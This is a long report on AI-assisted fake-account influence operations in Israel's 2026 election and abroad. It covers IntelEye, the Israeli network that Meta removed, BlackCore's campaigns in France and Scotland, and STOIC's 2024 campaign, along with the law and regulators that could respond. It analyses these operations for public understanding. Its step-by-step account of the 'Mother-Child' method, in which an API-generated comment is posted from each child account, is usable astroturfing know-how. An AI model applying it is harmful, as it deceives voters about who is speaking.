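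Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior likewise applies regardless of the operator's motive. IntelEye probably broke all three companies' rules by using purchased accounts to boost engagement, even if its explanation is entirely true. If its purpose was sincere, a platform might be lenient with the company, for example by letting its staff keep their own accounts, but would still have good grounds to remove the fake ones.

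## The reaction in Israel: press, politicians, regulators and election law

As of early December 2026, no complaint, investigation or penalty against IntelEye appears in press reports. It also appears that no political party or watchdog group has commented on the company by name, nor have the Central Elections Committee, the police, the Shin Bet security service or the National Cyber Directorate. A platform can remove accounts that break its rules, but it cannot make the company behind them hand over its records. Israeli police could do that with a court order, but there is no public sign that they have tried. An unannounced inquiry is possible, and a brief statement could have gone unnoticed.

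### How the Israeli press told the story

ynet published Edelson's news flash at about 6.20 p.m. on Friday 18 September, close to the start of the Sabbath. Yom Kippur, when the country largely shuts down, began that Sunday evening. These dates may explain a quiet weekend, but the election was still more than five weeks away.

Editors mostly treated the story as foreign or technology news. ynet put Edelson's longer article in its world section, under a headline that mentioned Iran's "bot army" before the Israeli company. The article began with the reaction in Washington. Walla followed on Saturday with a headline about Iran, China and Israeli companies, and included IntelEye's denial in the summary at the top. Fialkov, writing for the computer trade on Sunday, led with DeepSeek.

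The Jerusalem Post gave the fullest account, also on Saturday, in its business and innovation section. It wrote that IntelEye had run its accounts "to manipulate political discourse" before reporting that the company disputed this. The Russian-language site IsraelInfo was the most critical in tone, comparing the affair to the scandals over NSO and similar Israeli firms.

All these articles retold the Times's findings. None seems to have led to an Israeli investigation of what the accounts posted or who might have paid for them, although Hebrew-speaking reporters were better placed than the Times to find the comments and the people who replied to them. No article about IntelEye from Haaretz, Calcalist or Globes has surfaced, though a short or paywalled one may well exist.

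Globes covered AI in the campaign closely, but it focused on the parties. On 7 September, Yuval Einhorn reported in *Is It Permitted to Use Unreal Children in Election Propaganda?* (2026) that Netanyahu's party, Likud, was still the heaviest user of AI. On 19 October, Einhorn reported in *Ahead of the Election* (2026) that monitors had identified 35 deepfakes a day for three days in a row. Deepfakes are realistic pictures, video or sound made or altered with AI. A deepfake on a politician's own page is easier to report on than a network of commenters, because readers can see both the item and the person who posted it.

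### The election and the Shin Bet investigation

Israelis elected their 26th Knesset, or parliament, on 27 October 2026, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Final Results for Israel's 2026 Elections*. Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026) lists Likud first with 27 of the 120 seats. Yashar, the party of the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot, won 21 and Naftali Bennett's Together won 12. The parties of the outgoing coalition won 53 seats, the opposition bloc 48 and the Arab parties 19, so neither main bloc reached the 61 needed for a majority. Turnout was 77.9 per cent. The Central Elections Committee was still checking for minor errors when it released these figures on 30 October.

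Nothing suggests that IntelEye's accounts changed the result. There were about 5.69 million valid votes, or roughly 47,000 per seat. To gain one side a seat's worth of votes, each of the 1,000 working accounts would have had to win over about 47 people to that side. A party just short of its next seat would have needed far fewer, but the accounts argued for both sides and, according to Sellek, had little success.

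Suspicion of manipulation did follow the vote, but from another source. By 30 October, Supreme Court Justice Noam Sohlberg, who chairs the Central Elections Committee, had ordered the Shin Bet to investigate possible interference after its chief showed him classified intelligence. Globes' *Count complete* (2026) linked to a story about alleged Qatari interference, which Qatar denied. Israel National News reported that Dean Livne, the committee's acting director general, called the 30 October press reports "entirely unfounded". He said the investigation would not affect the final results and did not concern any one sector of the population.

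Livne's statement did not mention IntelEye. Because the intelligence is secret, it is unclear whether the investigation is a delayed response to the September story or whether it involves AI-run accounts at all.

### A warning about foreign states

Officials and researchers had been warning of online manipulation for months before the Times article, but were mostly worried about other countries. In the summer the state comptroller, who audits the government, concluded that foreign influence online could distort the election result and damage public confidence in it. The auditors found Israel's preparations "fundamentally deficient", according to *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026). They blamed the government and the prime minister for ignoring professional warnings for years.

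The comptroller mainly recommended a national policy, one government body to lead the work, and a coordinated plan against disinformation, bots and the misuse of AI. But the report, as Feuer's Hebrew article shows, defined foreign influence as illegitimate, covert action by a foreign party against the state's interests. A network run from Tel Aviv for an Israeli client, or for no client, falls outside that definition even if it uses the same model and kind of accounts as an Iranian network.

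In late July, Israeli media reported a similar warning from David Zini, the head of the Shin Bet, that Iran, Russia and China were trying to disrupt the election. He ranked foreign interference as the agency's second most serious concern, after very large terrorist attacks, and said the agency was devoting substantial resources to it. The Shin Bet had also sent teams abroad to learn how other countries dealt with such interference.

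The same week, Feuer's newspaper published the findings of a joint report by the Brandeis Institute and FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts. The report covered foreign networks posing as Israelis. Most of them attacked the right-wing government and tried to weaken trust in institutions, for example by spreading claims about the Central Elections Committee or police violence. They also spread despair and encouraged people to leave the country.

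One account in these networks posed as "Rebecca Elia", a 34-year-old from Tel Aviv who loved football and hated Netanyahu. Feuer found that he shared 45 Facebook friends with her, including journalists and academics. Her posts drew hundreds of likes. He also described fake accounts that expressed hatred of the left, the ultra-Orthodox or Arabs. IntelEye's accounts also posted on both sides.

The emphasis on foreign states continued after the IntelEye story. On 28 September, The Jerusalem Post published Mark Ginsberg's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns*, an analysis of AI-written Hebrew propaganda. Ginsberg wrote that Iranian networks ran most of the campaigns that researchers tracked in Israel. He also wrote that nearly one in five identified campaigns had planted material that Israeli media reported as genuine, but he did not say who calculated the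 figure. He complained that small watchdog groups were doing work that a permanent national institution should do.

The foreign threat was real. In *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), Alethea, a US company that investigates online manipulation, attributed a new wave of fake accounts to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation. More than 50 fake personas posted on X between 7 and 9 October, and over 1,000 other accounts then spread their posts. Some links led to a copy of Walla's news site with forged articles. The amplifying accounts were about as numerous as IntelEye's working accounts and also attracted little genuine engagement.

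Alethea published when the Russian accounts were created, how often they posted and which companies it believed were responsible. Nobody has published the same details about IntelEye. Governments and security firms are willing to pay for investigations of foreign operations, but few have a reason to investigate a domestic company unless a rival party thinks it has lost votes.

### Who would handle a domestic case?

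Domestic fake accounts also appeared in this campaign. FakeReporter identified more than 100 fake Instagram profiles that praised Itamar Ben Gvir, leader of the far-right party Otzma Yehudit, according to Avi Blizovsky of the science site Hayadan in *Not Just Deepfakes* (2026). The profiles, some of which had AI-generated pictures, attacked several of his right-wing rivals, including Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich. The researchers also found connections between the profiles and accounts linked to people in Otzma Yehudit's campaign.

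Blizovsky cautioned that such connections, or similar timing and wording, can support a suspicion but do not prove who ordered or paid for a network. In IntelEye's case, the operator has identified itself, so an investigator could start with its bank records and its instructions to the agents instead of guessing from patterns. That would make the case much easier to investigate, but no one has a duty to do so.

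It is hard to say which agency has that duty. A 2002 law makes the Shin Bet responsible for protecting the state and its democratic institutions against threats such as terrorism, espionage and subversion. It would have a clear reason to act if a hostile government had hired IntelEye, but a much weaker one if the client was an Israeli party or there was no client. The National Cyber Directorate mainly protects computer systems from attack, and nobody has accused IntelEye of attacking one. The police need a suspected crime to investigate. The Central Elections Committee can stop unlawful campaigning, but it is not an investigative body and usually acts on petitions.

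The State Attorney's Office has a cyber unit that asks platforms to remove illegal content, although the platforms can refuse. The unit could have asked Meta or TikTok to take down IntelEye's accounts if it thought they broke Israeli law. Taking them down would have removed the comments without establishing why the company made them.

Which body should investigate depends on who the client was, but it would take an investigation to find out whether there was a client. A single lead authority, as the comptroller proposed for foreign influence, would help only if it also covered operators whose nationality or funder was still unknown. It would also need some independence from the company's customers. IntelEye had worked for several ministries without pay, and those ministries would be poorly placed to investigate it.

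### What Israeli law forbids

Israel has several laws that could apply to fake accounts in an election, but their authors had other problems in mind.

| Law or ruling | Relevant restrictions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Elections (Modes of Propaganda) Law, 1959 | Printed election notices must name those responsible; limits on using the army or young children in campaigns; no unfair interference with a rival's campaign | Injunctions from the committee's chair; police and prosecutors |
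| Committee ruling on anonymous messages, 2019 | Election messages online must also name those responsible | Committee's chair |
| Political Parties (Financing) Law, 1973 | Limits on party funding and, since 2017, on outside groups that campaign | State comptroller |
| Protection of Privacy Law, 1981 | Certain uses of people's names, pictures and personal data without consent | Privacy Protection Authority; courts |
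| Computers Law, 1995 | Unlawful access to computers; some forms of false computer information | Police and prosecutors |

#### Election propaganda

The Knesset passed the 1959 law when campaigns used posters, newspapers and radio. The law does not define "election propaganda" precisely. In cases about broadcasts, Israeli judges have asked whether an item's dominant effect is to persuade voters or to inform or entertain them.

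This test could hurt IntelEye's defence because it depends on how a comment affects its audience. A comment urging people to vote against Netanyahu may persuade a reader just as much even if its author only wanted to see whether Facebook would delete it. A comment such as "interesting, tell us more" under a politician's post would be much harder to classify as propaganda, though it might still raise the post's engagement. Without examples of the comments, nobody outside the company can say how many would meet the test.

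In 2017 a public committee led by Dorit Beinisch, a former Supreme Court president, recommended updating the law for the internet. The Knesset had not done so as the next election approached, so in February 2019 Justice Hanan Melcer, then chair of the Central Elections Committee, issued a ruling that extended the naming requirement to online messages. Parties now had to sign attacks they published on Facebook, as they already did for those they posted on walls.

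Whether the ruling covers IntelEye depends largely on who, if anyone, paid for its comments. Melcer's ruling dealt with parties, candidates and people acting for them. If a party paid, the duty to sign the comments would be fairly clear. If nobody did, the committee could apply the ruling only by deciding that a company with no stake in the election can still publish election propaganda. The wording of the old law gives some support for this, since voters need to know who is behind a notice regardless of who ordered it, but extending the ruling that far would be new.

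The committee's main remedy, an injunction, is also poorly suited to a case that becomes public late, because it can only stop a violation or prevent its repetition. Once the agents had stopped operating, there might have been nothing left to stop, and only a criminal case could have punished what had already happened.

#### Money

The party-financing law also covers organisations that do not belong to a party if they try to persuade people to vote for or against a list of candidates and spend more than a set amount. IntelEye could answer that it had no such aim, and its posts on both sides would help it more here than in an argument about research ethics. Whether it reached the spending threshold would depend more on the cost of staff time and computing than on the cheap accounts.

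The comptroller could penalise a party that had paid the company and left the payment out of its accounts. That would be the simplest violation to prove, because it requires an invoice rather than a judgement about what hundreds of comments meant.

#### Privacy and computer crime

Privacy law could apply with or without a political client if the purchased accounts used real people's names or photographs, particularly for commercial gain. It could also apply if the agents stored information about the users they answered. An agent needs to read a person's comments to reply convincingly, and a file of those comments may reveal how that person votes. Israeli law treats data about political opinions as especially sensitive, and amendments that took effect in August 2025 gave the Privacy Protection Authority stronger powers to impose fines.

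It is not known what data IntelEye kept. The authority could ask about this without first deciding whether the accounts were research or propaganda, so it may be the best placed of the existing regulators to begin.

The Computers Law would matter most if some of the 10,000 accounts had belonged to people who never agreed to sell them. Logging in to a stolen account could count as unlawful access, even if someone else had stolen it. The law also forbids creating or passing on computer information that is likely to mislead, given its purpose. Read literally, this could cover a profile of an invented voter. It could also cover many dating-site profiles, so a court would probably require something more serious than a false name before convicting anyone.

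### The AI rulings of 2026

Sohlberg did issue several decisions about AI during the campaign. They concerned material that politicians had published openly.

On 26 July Sohlberg ordered Smotrich to delete a video about Eisenkot. The video showed an event that never happened and wrongly linked Eisenkot to an Arab politician, according to Maariv's *A New Era in Election Propaganda* (2026). Maariv identified the politician as Mansour Abbas, leader of the Israeli party Ra'am, but ynet's headline named the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas. A note at the end of the video said AI had been involved, but Sohlberg thought viewers could easily miss it, Amir Ettinger reported in ynet's *Drawing a Red Line* (2026). Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) treated the decision as a precedent.

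Eleven days later Sohlberg ordered Eisenkot to remove a video in which Eisenkot appeared with AI-made soldiers. Likud had complained about the video, and Sohlberg ruled that it created a forbidden link between Eisenkot's party and the army. Ettinger and Moran Azulay wrote in *Sohlberg Ordered Eisenkot to Remove a Video* (2026) that the soldiers did not exist and that Eisenkot's campaign made the video before the seasonal ban on using the army in campaigns began. Sohlberg also set limits on a campaign by Benny Gantz, a former defence minister, in a dispute over AI-made children, according to Einhorn.

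Together, these rulings mean that a campaign cannot avoid an election rule by using artificial people instead of real ones. The same reasoning could apply to IntelEye. If a faint label at the end of a video does not do enough to stop voters being misled, an invented Israeli who argues about the prime minister with no label seems worse.

The comparison is limited because Smotrich's video misrepresented what a candidate had done, while an AI-written comment may express an opinion that thousands of real voters share and mislead readers only about who holds it. To treat the two alike, the committee would have to decide that misrepresenting who is speaking can deceive voters as misrepresenting an event does. None of the reported rulings addressed that question. No party had an obvious reason to raise it over IntelEye's accounts, since a Likud lawyer who complained about the posts against Netanyahu,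 for example, would have drawn attention to the ones supporting him.

### Stricter rules and political speech

Three months before the Times article, Shuki Tausig wrote on the media watchdog site The Seventh Eye that Israel was a kind of laboratory for new election technology, which campaigns sometimes tried before anyone had set the rules. His piece, *Informant Lines, Databases and AI* (2026), was mainly about collecting data on voters and using it to influence them. IntelEye's explanation fits his description well, since the company says it used a public debate about an election to test its software.

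In *The Message Is Allowed, the Pixel Is Forbidden* (2026), published on 24 August, a Walla columnist criticised the committee on different grounds, arguing that it was spending hours on whether a cannon visible for a few seconds in an AI-made video counted as misuse of army property while bots and false information spread. This is a little unfair to Sohlberg, who has to answer the petitions he receives, but it identifies a real weakness in relying on petitions. Politicians complain about what their rivals publish, and the accounts nobody can trace go unexamined.

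People who want the state to be careful with political speech also have a good case. *Sohlberg on the AI Video* (Ettinger, 2026) reports that on 1 October Sohlberg refused to ban another of Smotrich's AI videos, saying it was in very bad taste but he had no grounds to disqualify it. If the committee removed whatever it found ugly, it would soon be deciding which insults voters could hear. Because politicians appoint most of its members, people would always suspect it of protecting somebody.

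Anonymity needs protection as well. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to make an internet provider identify commenters who had allegedly defamed Rami Mor. The majority linked anonymity to free expression and privacy, and found that no law set out a procedure for identifying the commenters. A civil servant who criticises a minister, or an ultra-Orthodox voter who disagrees with a rabbi, may have no other safe way to speak. Requiring everyone to prove their identity before discussing an election would silence some of these people, while a well-funded operator could still buy verified accounts.

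Another danger is that real people will be mistaken for bots. Shortly before the April 2019 election, the researchers Noam Rotem and Yuval Adam described a network of hundreds of accounts that promoted Netanyahu. Some of the users turned out to be real people, and Netanyahu presented one of them at a press conference. Agents that write like ordinary voters will make such errors more likely, because the two will be harder to tell apart.

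Civil liberties groups have also objected to the cyber unit's requests to platforms, which can lead to a post being removed without its author being heard in court. The Supreme Court rejected their petition in 2021. If the unit began targeting suspected bots, a wrongly accused voter might lose an account in the last week of a campaign and get it back only after polling day.

These objections apply more strongly to rules that make individuals identify themselves than to a duty on companies. Parliament could require any organisation that uses software to run several accounts in an election debate to label the accounts and keep a record of the instructions it gives the software. A person with one pseudonymous account would be unaffected. If labels would ruin a test, researchers could ask the committee for confidential permission to leave them off until a fixed date, and would have to tell the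 public afterwards. The rule would not catch an operator who stayed hidden, but IntelEye has said that the accounts were its own.

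## The second company, and the Israeli influence-for-hire network Meta removed

Very little is public about the other Israeli company in the Times report. It is private, and the news coverage does not name it. Officials described the four campaigns as a group, saying, for example, that they used Chinese open-weight models. Those descriptions presumably apply to this company too, but a group description can fit a single case badly, as the dispute over the origin of IntelEye's accounts shows.

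Several reports in 2026 described Israeli operators in the influence-for-hire business, which run influence operations for paying clients. None of the reports appears to connect its operator with the Times article, so they give no clear basis for naming the second company. They do include lists of accounts, descriptions of methods and examples of posts, which the coverage of the Times article lacks. Meta published the best-documented case on 27 August 2026, three weeks before the Times article.

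### What Meta removed

Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Facebook Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that belonged to one network originating in Israel. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of the Pages. The network also operated on TikTok and X and had its own websites. Meta linked the network to individuals in Israel, whom it did not name, and concluded that they were probably working for several clients.

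The network targeted people in eight countries. In France, the United Kingdom and Australia, it spread hostility to immigrants and Muslims. It criticised the governments of Iran and Angola, published partisan material in Togo and Gabon, and focused a small cluster of accounts on New York's mayoral campaign.

This variety supports Meta's conclusion about the clients. A single customer might want to attack both the Iranian government and Muslim immigration to Europe, but would have less obvious reason to care about party politics in Gabon. But Meta published no contracts or payment records, so the number of clients is unknown.

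The Israeli network's operators spent only about $100 on advertising, so they needed another way to reach people. By comparison, a network that Meta linked to freelancers probably working for Russians had just 38 accounts and Pages but spent about $21,400.

### How "Mother-Child" worked

The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The "mothers" were a few main accounts and Pages that posted the message. They posed as local news outlets, civic groups, religious organisations and political activists. The "children" were clusters of simpler, automated accounts that commented on the mothers' posts.

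Meta did not publish the operators' software, but its description suggests a process like this:

1. A mother account publishes a post, for example one criticising a candidate for mayor.
2. A program sends the post to an AI platform through its API, an interface that lets one piece of software use another without a person typing anything.
3. The AI model generates a comment that fits the post, and the program publishes it from a child account.
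4. The program repeats this with other child accounts, so that the post collects many different comments.
5. The comments raise the post's engagement, so more people may see it, and some of them add real comments.

AI mainly improves the third step, because the comments no longer repeat one another the way a scripted bot's comments do. A comment about the candidate's housing policy may also start an argument.

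The arrangement also protects the accounts that are hardest to replace. A mother account needs a believable name, a history of posts and an audience, which may take months to build, while a child account needs little more than a name and a picture. If a platform removes fifty child accounts, the operator can add fifty more while the mother keeps its followers. But the child accounts keep appearing beneath the same few accounts, which gives investigators a pattern to follow.

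This process does not require an AI agent. The operator can decide in advance which posts need comments and how many, and use the model only to write them. Meta described the network as an example of AI "embedded within automated systems", a passage that The Jerusalem Post quoted in its article about IntelEye. Meta did not say that the model chose its own targets or planned the campaign, though readers could easily have taken the passage as a description of agents.

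Meta also did not say how much the comments increased the mothers' reach. Measuring that would require comparing posts that received the comments with similar posts that did not, and Meta published no such comparison.

### Why followers per account is misleading

The network's 248,000 followers across 1,044 Instagram accounts average about 238 per account, roughly as many as an ordinary person has. But its structure was probably very different from a thousand minor accounts with about that many followers each.

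Meta did not publish how many of the Instagram accounts were mothers or how the followers were divided among the accounts, so the figures in this example are invented. If 20 of the accounts were mothers with 12,000 followers each, and nobody followed more than one of them, they would have 240,000 followers in total. The other 1,024 accounts would share the remaining 8,000, or about eight each. The average would still be 238, though no account in the network would have close to that many.

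The average may be too low, because Meta counted the accounts that followed "one or more" of the network's accounts, so someone who followed three of them counted once. If every follower had followed three, the true average would have been about 713.

Follower counts are also a poor measure of what the child accounts did, because an account with no followers can still be seen by everyone who reads the comments under a popular post.

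The whole network's follower count is more useful, although some of the followers may have been fake. The network's own 1,044 Instagram accounts could have supplied only about 0.4 per cent of the 248,000 followers. Any large group of fake followers would have had to come from elsewhere, such as a supplier of the kind the NATO centre tested. Meta did not estimate how many of the followers were real people.

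### How the network compares with IntelEye

Both networks used automated comments to raise engagement, which is their closest similarity. They were also similar in size. Meta removed 1,259 accounts, not counting Pages, and IntelEye had about 1,000 working accounts.

| | Network removed by Meta | IntelEye |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Eight countries, not including Israel | Israel |
| AI | One AI platform's API | Agents built on DeepSeek |
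| Posts that received comments | Mainly the network's own | Not known |
| Clients | Probably several | None reported |
| Operator | Individuals in Israel, not named | Confirmed by a co-founder |
| Stated purpose | None published | Defensive research |

The row on posts matters most for judging IntelEye's explanation. In the network Meta removed, the child accounts promoted mother accounts that the operators also controlled, so an investigator could work out the campaign's aims by reading the mother accounts' posts. Nobody has published whose posts IntelEye's agents commented on. If the agents mostly commented on a few test pages the company had set up, that would fit an experiment, but if they kept returning to one party's candidates, it would look much more like a service for that party.

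The difference in AI also matters because a model used through an API is usually hosted, so its provider could notice a customer requesting thousands of political comments. Meta did not name the AI platform or say whether it had warned the provider.

There is no evidence that IntelEye ran the network Meta removed. Meta did not mention IntelEye, but that does not clear the company, because Meta's report mostly covered action it took in the first half of 2026, and the Times placed IntelEye's campaign in the summer.

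### BlackCore and the French local elections

A French investigation from the same months did name an Israeli company, BlackCore. Viginum, the government service that monitors foreign interference online, detected a network of websites and fake accounts before France's municipal elections on 15 and 22 March 2026. It called the operation Rokh Solis and later connected it with BlackCore.

The operation targeted La France Insoumise (LFI), a left-wing party that supports the Palestinian cause, and three of its candidates for mayor: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Websites and Facebook pages accused Delogu and Piquemal of serious crimes, using claims that Viginum judged clearly inaccurate or misleading. One site posed as the blog of a woman who had worked for Delogu. One page copied the name and posts of a child-protection charity before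 publishing accusations against Piquemal.

The operators also staged an argument between two invented groups. A website claimed to help Muslims choose candidates and listed 108 people on the left, most of them from LFI. Accounts using the name of Forsane Alizza, a dissolved Islamist group, praised the site. A fictitious Catholic nationalist movement then warned voters about it. Viginum concluded that the argument was probably meant to attract engagement and ultimately to divide the public over the place of Muslims in France.

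In this documented case, two groups of fake accounts took opposing sides but served a single campaign, because both made LFI look like the party of religious separatism. Nothing shows that IntelEye's two-sided posting had a similar hidden aim, but the French case makes it harder to treat such posting as a sign of neutrality.

Much of the promotion was clumsy. On 21 February, nine accounts commented on the same video about Delogu at 12.40. On 6 March, at least 21 accounts posted the same link beneath a post by Piquemal within about a minute. Of the 416 accounts that followed the supposed blogger on X, 403 dated from the same day. Three days after Viginum counted them, only 13 followers were left, probably because X had suspended the rest.

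Viginum found that the operation had very little visibility before the vote, despite many attempts to promote it. The Catholic movement's TikTok account was a partial exception, with 112,500 followers. But it had previously published anti-Muslim videos in English under a different identity, so many of its followers may have joined before it turned to French politics and may have been of little use to the operation.

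French authorities counted four cases of foreign interference in those elections, including this operation. In an interview with the French think tank IRIS (2026), Anne-Sophie Dhiver of Viginum attributed two of the others to known pro-Russian groups.

### The evidence against BlackCore

Le Monde exposed part of the operation on 9 March, and most of the central accounts disappeared soon afterward. In early April, Viginum still described only a "new informational modus operandi", according to Euronews (2026). Reuters named BlackCore in May, and Viginum published its technical findings on 11 June.

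Some of the evidence pointed to Israel without identifying a company. Viginum found Hebrew characters in the names of image files on one of the websites, and location data placed the Catholic movement's TikTok account in Israel. Two Facebook accounts later changed from French names to Israeli ones and listed Israeli towns as their homes. An operator could have planted these clues to mislead investigators, but only by doing so in several places over many months.

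The evidence for BlackCore itself came mainly from its websites and servers. The company's web address dates from 22 August 2025, the month when many of the X accounts that later promoted the French material changed their names. On a demonstration page, BlackCore claimed to have 1,600 avatars (invented identities) on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The page also described joining online communities, a tactic Viginum had seen in the French operation. At least 20 of the French network's accounts joined the same political Facebook group on one day in September 2025.

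Viginum then examined a server that hosted one of BlackCore's pages. Three other web addresses used the same server. One was a misspelling of BlackCore's name. The other two led to a collection of tools, including one that used a language model to find Facebook groups on a chosen subject and another that apparently managed avatars. The misspelling makes it less likely that the addresses shared a server by coincidence, as unrelated customers of a hosting company can.

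The tools do not prove who used them against LFI. Viginum called BlackCore "probably" the source of the French campaigns, but said it could not yet establish the operators' identity or exact role. It found no sign that BlackCore was a registered company and described a wider group of Israeli technology firms around it. The name BlackCore may be a brand that several businesses use, or a front for one of them.

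Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said publicly when he presented the findings that the agency also could not establish who ordered the campaign, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). French authorities had opened a criminal investigation into suspected offences including foreign espionage and election fraud using false news, according to The Jerusalem Post.

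BlackCore did not answer repeated messages from Reuters in May, according to the version of the Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not establish who was behind BlackCore or where it was based, and found no trace of it in Israeli company records. BlackCore's website and LinkedIn page disappeared after the first articles. It still had not replied when Viginum made its announcement in June, when France was also asking Israel for an explanation, as L'Orient Today reported.

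BlackCore's case is harder to assess than IntelEye's in one respect, because BlackCore has neither admitted running the accounts nor explained them. Sellek gave a purpose for IntelEye's accounts and some numbers that outsiders can test. BlackCore's sales pages may also have exaggerated what it could do.

### New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo

Brillant said the same methods also appeared to have been used in New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo. The evidence varies widely between these places.

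Several accounts from the French network joined Facebook groups for New York neighbourhoods in October 2025, a month before the city's mayoral election. Viginum found that two of them shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, a candidate. This does not show that his campaign knew about the accounts. Brillant did not say whom the operation was targeting, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, and the FBI declined to comment.

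The Scottish activity was larger. Viginum counted at least 256 accounts on X that posted about 1,400 comments in four waves between January and May 2026. Nearly four-fifths of the comments appeared under posts by First Minister John Swinney, his Scottish National Party or the Scottish government. The same accounts had promoted a supposed Palestinian charity whose website shared a mail server with one of the tool sites. This links the accounts to BlackCore's technical network, but less directly than a BlackCore page naming Scotland would.

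The clearest sign of a customer is in Angola. A BlackCore page mentioned training for the Angolan government in February 2026. Viginum also found 48 Facebook accounts that promoted the government and the ruling party, the MPLA. Accounts from the French network had liked some of their posts, and a few of their comments on Angolan government announcements were in French instead of Portuguese, probably by mistake.

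Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab separately examined BlackCore's infrastructure. In *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), they described the company without qualification as an Israeli influence-for-hire company. They found that its training for Angolan government employees included launching an influence operation under supervision. Alexander Antipov of the Russian security site SecurityLab summarised the company's offer in *Fakes, Bots and “Correct” Comments* (2026) as a complete package of invented people, content, artificial promotion and analytics.

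The Angolan government did not immediately respond to a request for comment in June, TRT World reported. An Angolan law targeting fake accounts, bots and coordinated campaigns took effect in August. *Angola’s “fake news” law reveals a fear of the truth* (Maka Angola, 2026) discussed the law alongside Viginum's findings and warned that the law could let the government decide what is true.

There is less evidence on Togo. Viginum traced a phone number on the supposed charity's website to a TikTok account that gave its location as Israel and had promoted the opening of an Israeli hospital in Togo. A customer linked to the charity's logo had also left reviews for AI-made videos that seemed intended for viewers in Togo or Gabon. These are signs of interest in the two countries, but they do not show the size of any campaign there.

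### Did Meta and Viginum find the same network?

Meta did not name BlackCore in its account of the Israeli network, and no published source appears to confirm that the two cases are the same. Their targets overlap enough to make a connection likely.

| Place | Meta's Israeli network | Viginum on BlackCore and linked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| France | Criticism of municipal candidates; claims of "Islamization" | Attacks on LFI and three of its candidates; staged quarrel about Islam |
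| United States | Small cluster aimed at New York's mayoral campaign | Accounts in New York groups; two shared Cuomo's posts |
| United Kingdom | Anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim posts | Comments aimed at Swinney and his party in Scotland |
| Angola | Anti-government posts | 48 accounts supporting the government |
| Togo | Partisan content | TikTok account and orders for videos |
| Gabon | Partisan content | Possible order for videos |
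| Australia | Anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim posts | Not listed |
| Iran | Anti-government posts | Not listed |

An Israeli operation that targeted French municipal candidates, a New York mayoral race, Togo and Angola within about a year is much more unusual than one that targeted only France and the United States. Those two countries are weak evidence by themselves because many influence operations target them. The methods also match, as both investigations describe main accounts with invented local identities and clusters of automated accounts that commented on their posts. Press reports in May said that Meta had traced the activity against the French candidates to Israel.

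Angola is the main difficulty, because Meta described posts against the government and Viginum described accounts supporting it. Meta may have found different accounts, or the operators may have worked for clients on both sides. The operators may also have created a fake opposition for their pro-government accounts to argue with, as they did with the two invented groups in France. Or one of the descriptions may be wrong. Meta published too little about Angola for an outsider to tell which explanation is right.

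The other differences are easier to explain. Meta can examine technical data on its own platforms that Viginum cannot see, so it could find accounts aimed at Australia or Iran that had no public connection to France. Viginum found the Scottish comments on X, which Meta does not control.

Comparing the accounts would test the connection much better than comparing the countries targeted. Viginum published the names and ID numbers of many of the Facebook accounts it found, and Meta shares technical indicators from its cases with researchers. If the same accounts or web addresses appear in both sets, the evidence for a connection would no longer depend on similar targets. Meta could also confirm the connection directly.

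A match would still not identify the second company in the Times report. BlackCore is an obvious candidate for speculation because it is Israeli and commercial, and because the Citizen Lab published its research the day before the Times article. But Viginum did not link BlackCore's comments to a Chinese open-weight model, and the only AI model it identified in the French operation was Google's Gemini, which generated images for two of the websites. Viginum also described several other Israeli firms that do similar work, so the Times's sources may have meant a company that has not yet appeared in any public report.

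## STOIC in 2024: an earlier Israeli firm, and who can shut a model off

STOIC, another Tel Aviv company, used AI to write political comments for fake accounts two years before the Times wrote about IntelEye. Founded in 2017, it called itself a political marketing and business intelligence firm. On 29 May 2024 Meta announced that it had removed a network linked to STOIC, and a day later OpenAI announced that it had closed the network's OpenAI accounts. STOIC generated the comments with OpenAI's hosted models, so OpenAI could cut off its access, which the maker of a downloaded model could not have done.

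### What STOIC's accounts posted

The campaign began in October 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza. Meta reported that the accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, and mainly addressed people in the United States and Canada. They called for the release of hostages, praised Israel's military and criticised UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Some claimed that "radical Islam" threatened liberal values in Canada.

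The accounts' targets included more than a dozen members of the US Congress, many of them Black Democrats, whom they urged to keep funding Israel's military. The replies often had little to do with the posts they answered. When Representative Ritchie Torres wrote about fire safety, one account replied that Hamas was "perpetrating the conflict". OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) gives another example, a complaint about Qatar "buying up" America in reply to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music.

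STOIC also worked on subjects unrelated to Gaza. It generated Hebrew posts praising the Histadrut, Israel's main trade union federation, and in May 2024 it began criticising India's ruling party. It also seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana. Some accounts that had posted about Canada later switched to India or the Histadrut. An operator might keep a stock of established accounts partly so that it can reuse them in this way, and IntelEye could have kept such a stock.

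### Who was reported to have paid

A week after the two announcements, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign aimed at Americans and allocated about $2 million to it. The article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), cited Israeli officials and documents. The ministry denied any involvement and any connection with STOIC, which did not respond to the Times.

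It is less clear who wanted the other posts. A ministry that deals with Jews abroad had no obvious reason to attack India's government or praise an Israeli union. STOIC may have had other customers or been testing its methods, but neither OpenAI nor the Times named a client for these posts.

Strong evidence links the campaign to STOIC itself. FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, found that five of the campaign's websites shared an internet address. The sites' public source code mentioned STOIC's web domain and a programmer whose username resembled a co-founder's name, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024). Meta and OpenAI, which could examine activity on their own services, also named the company.

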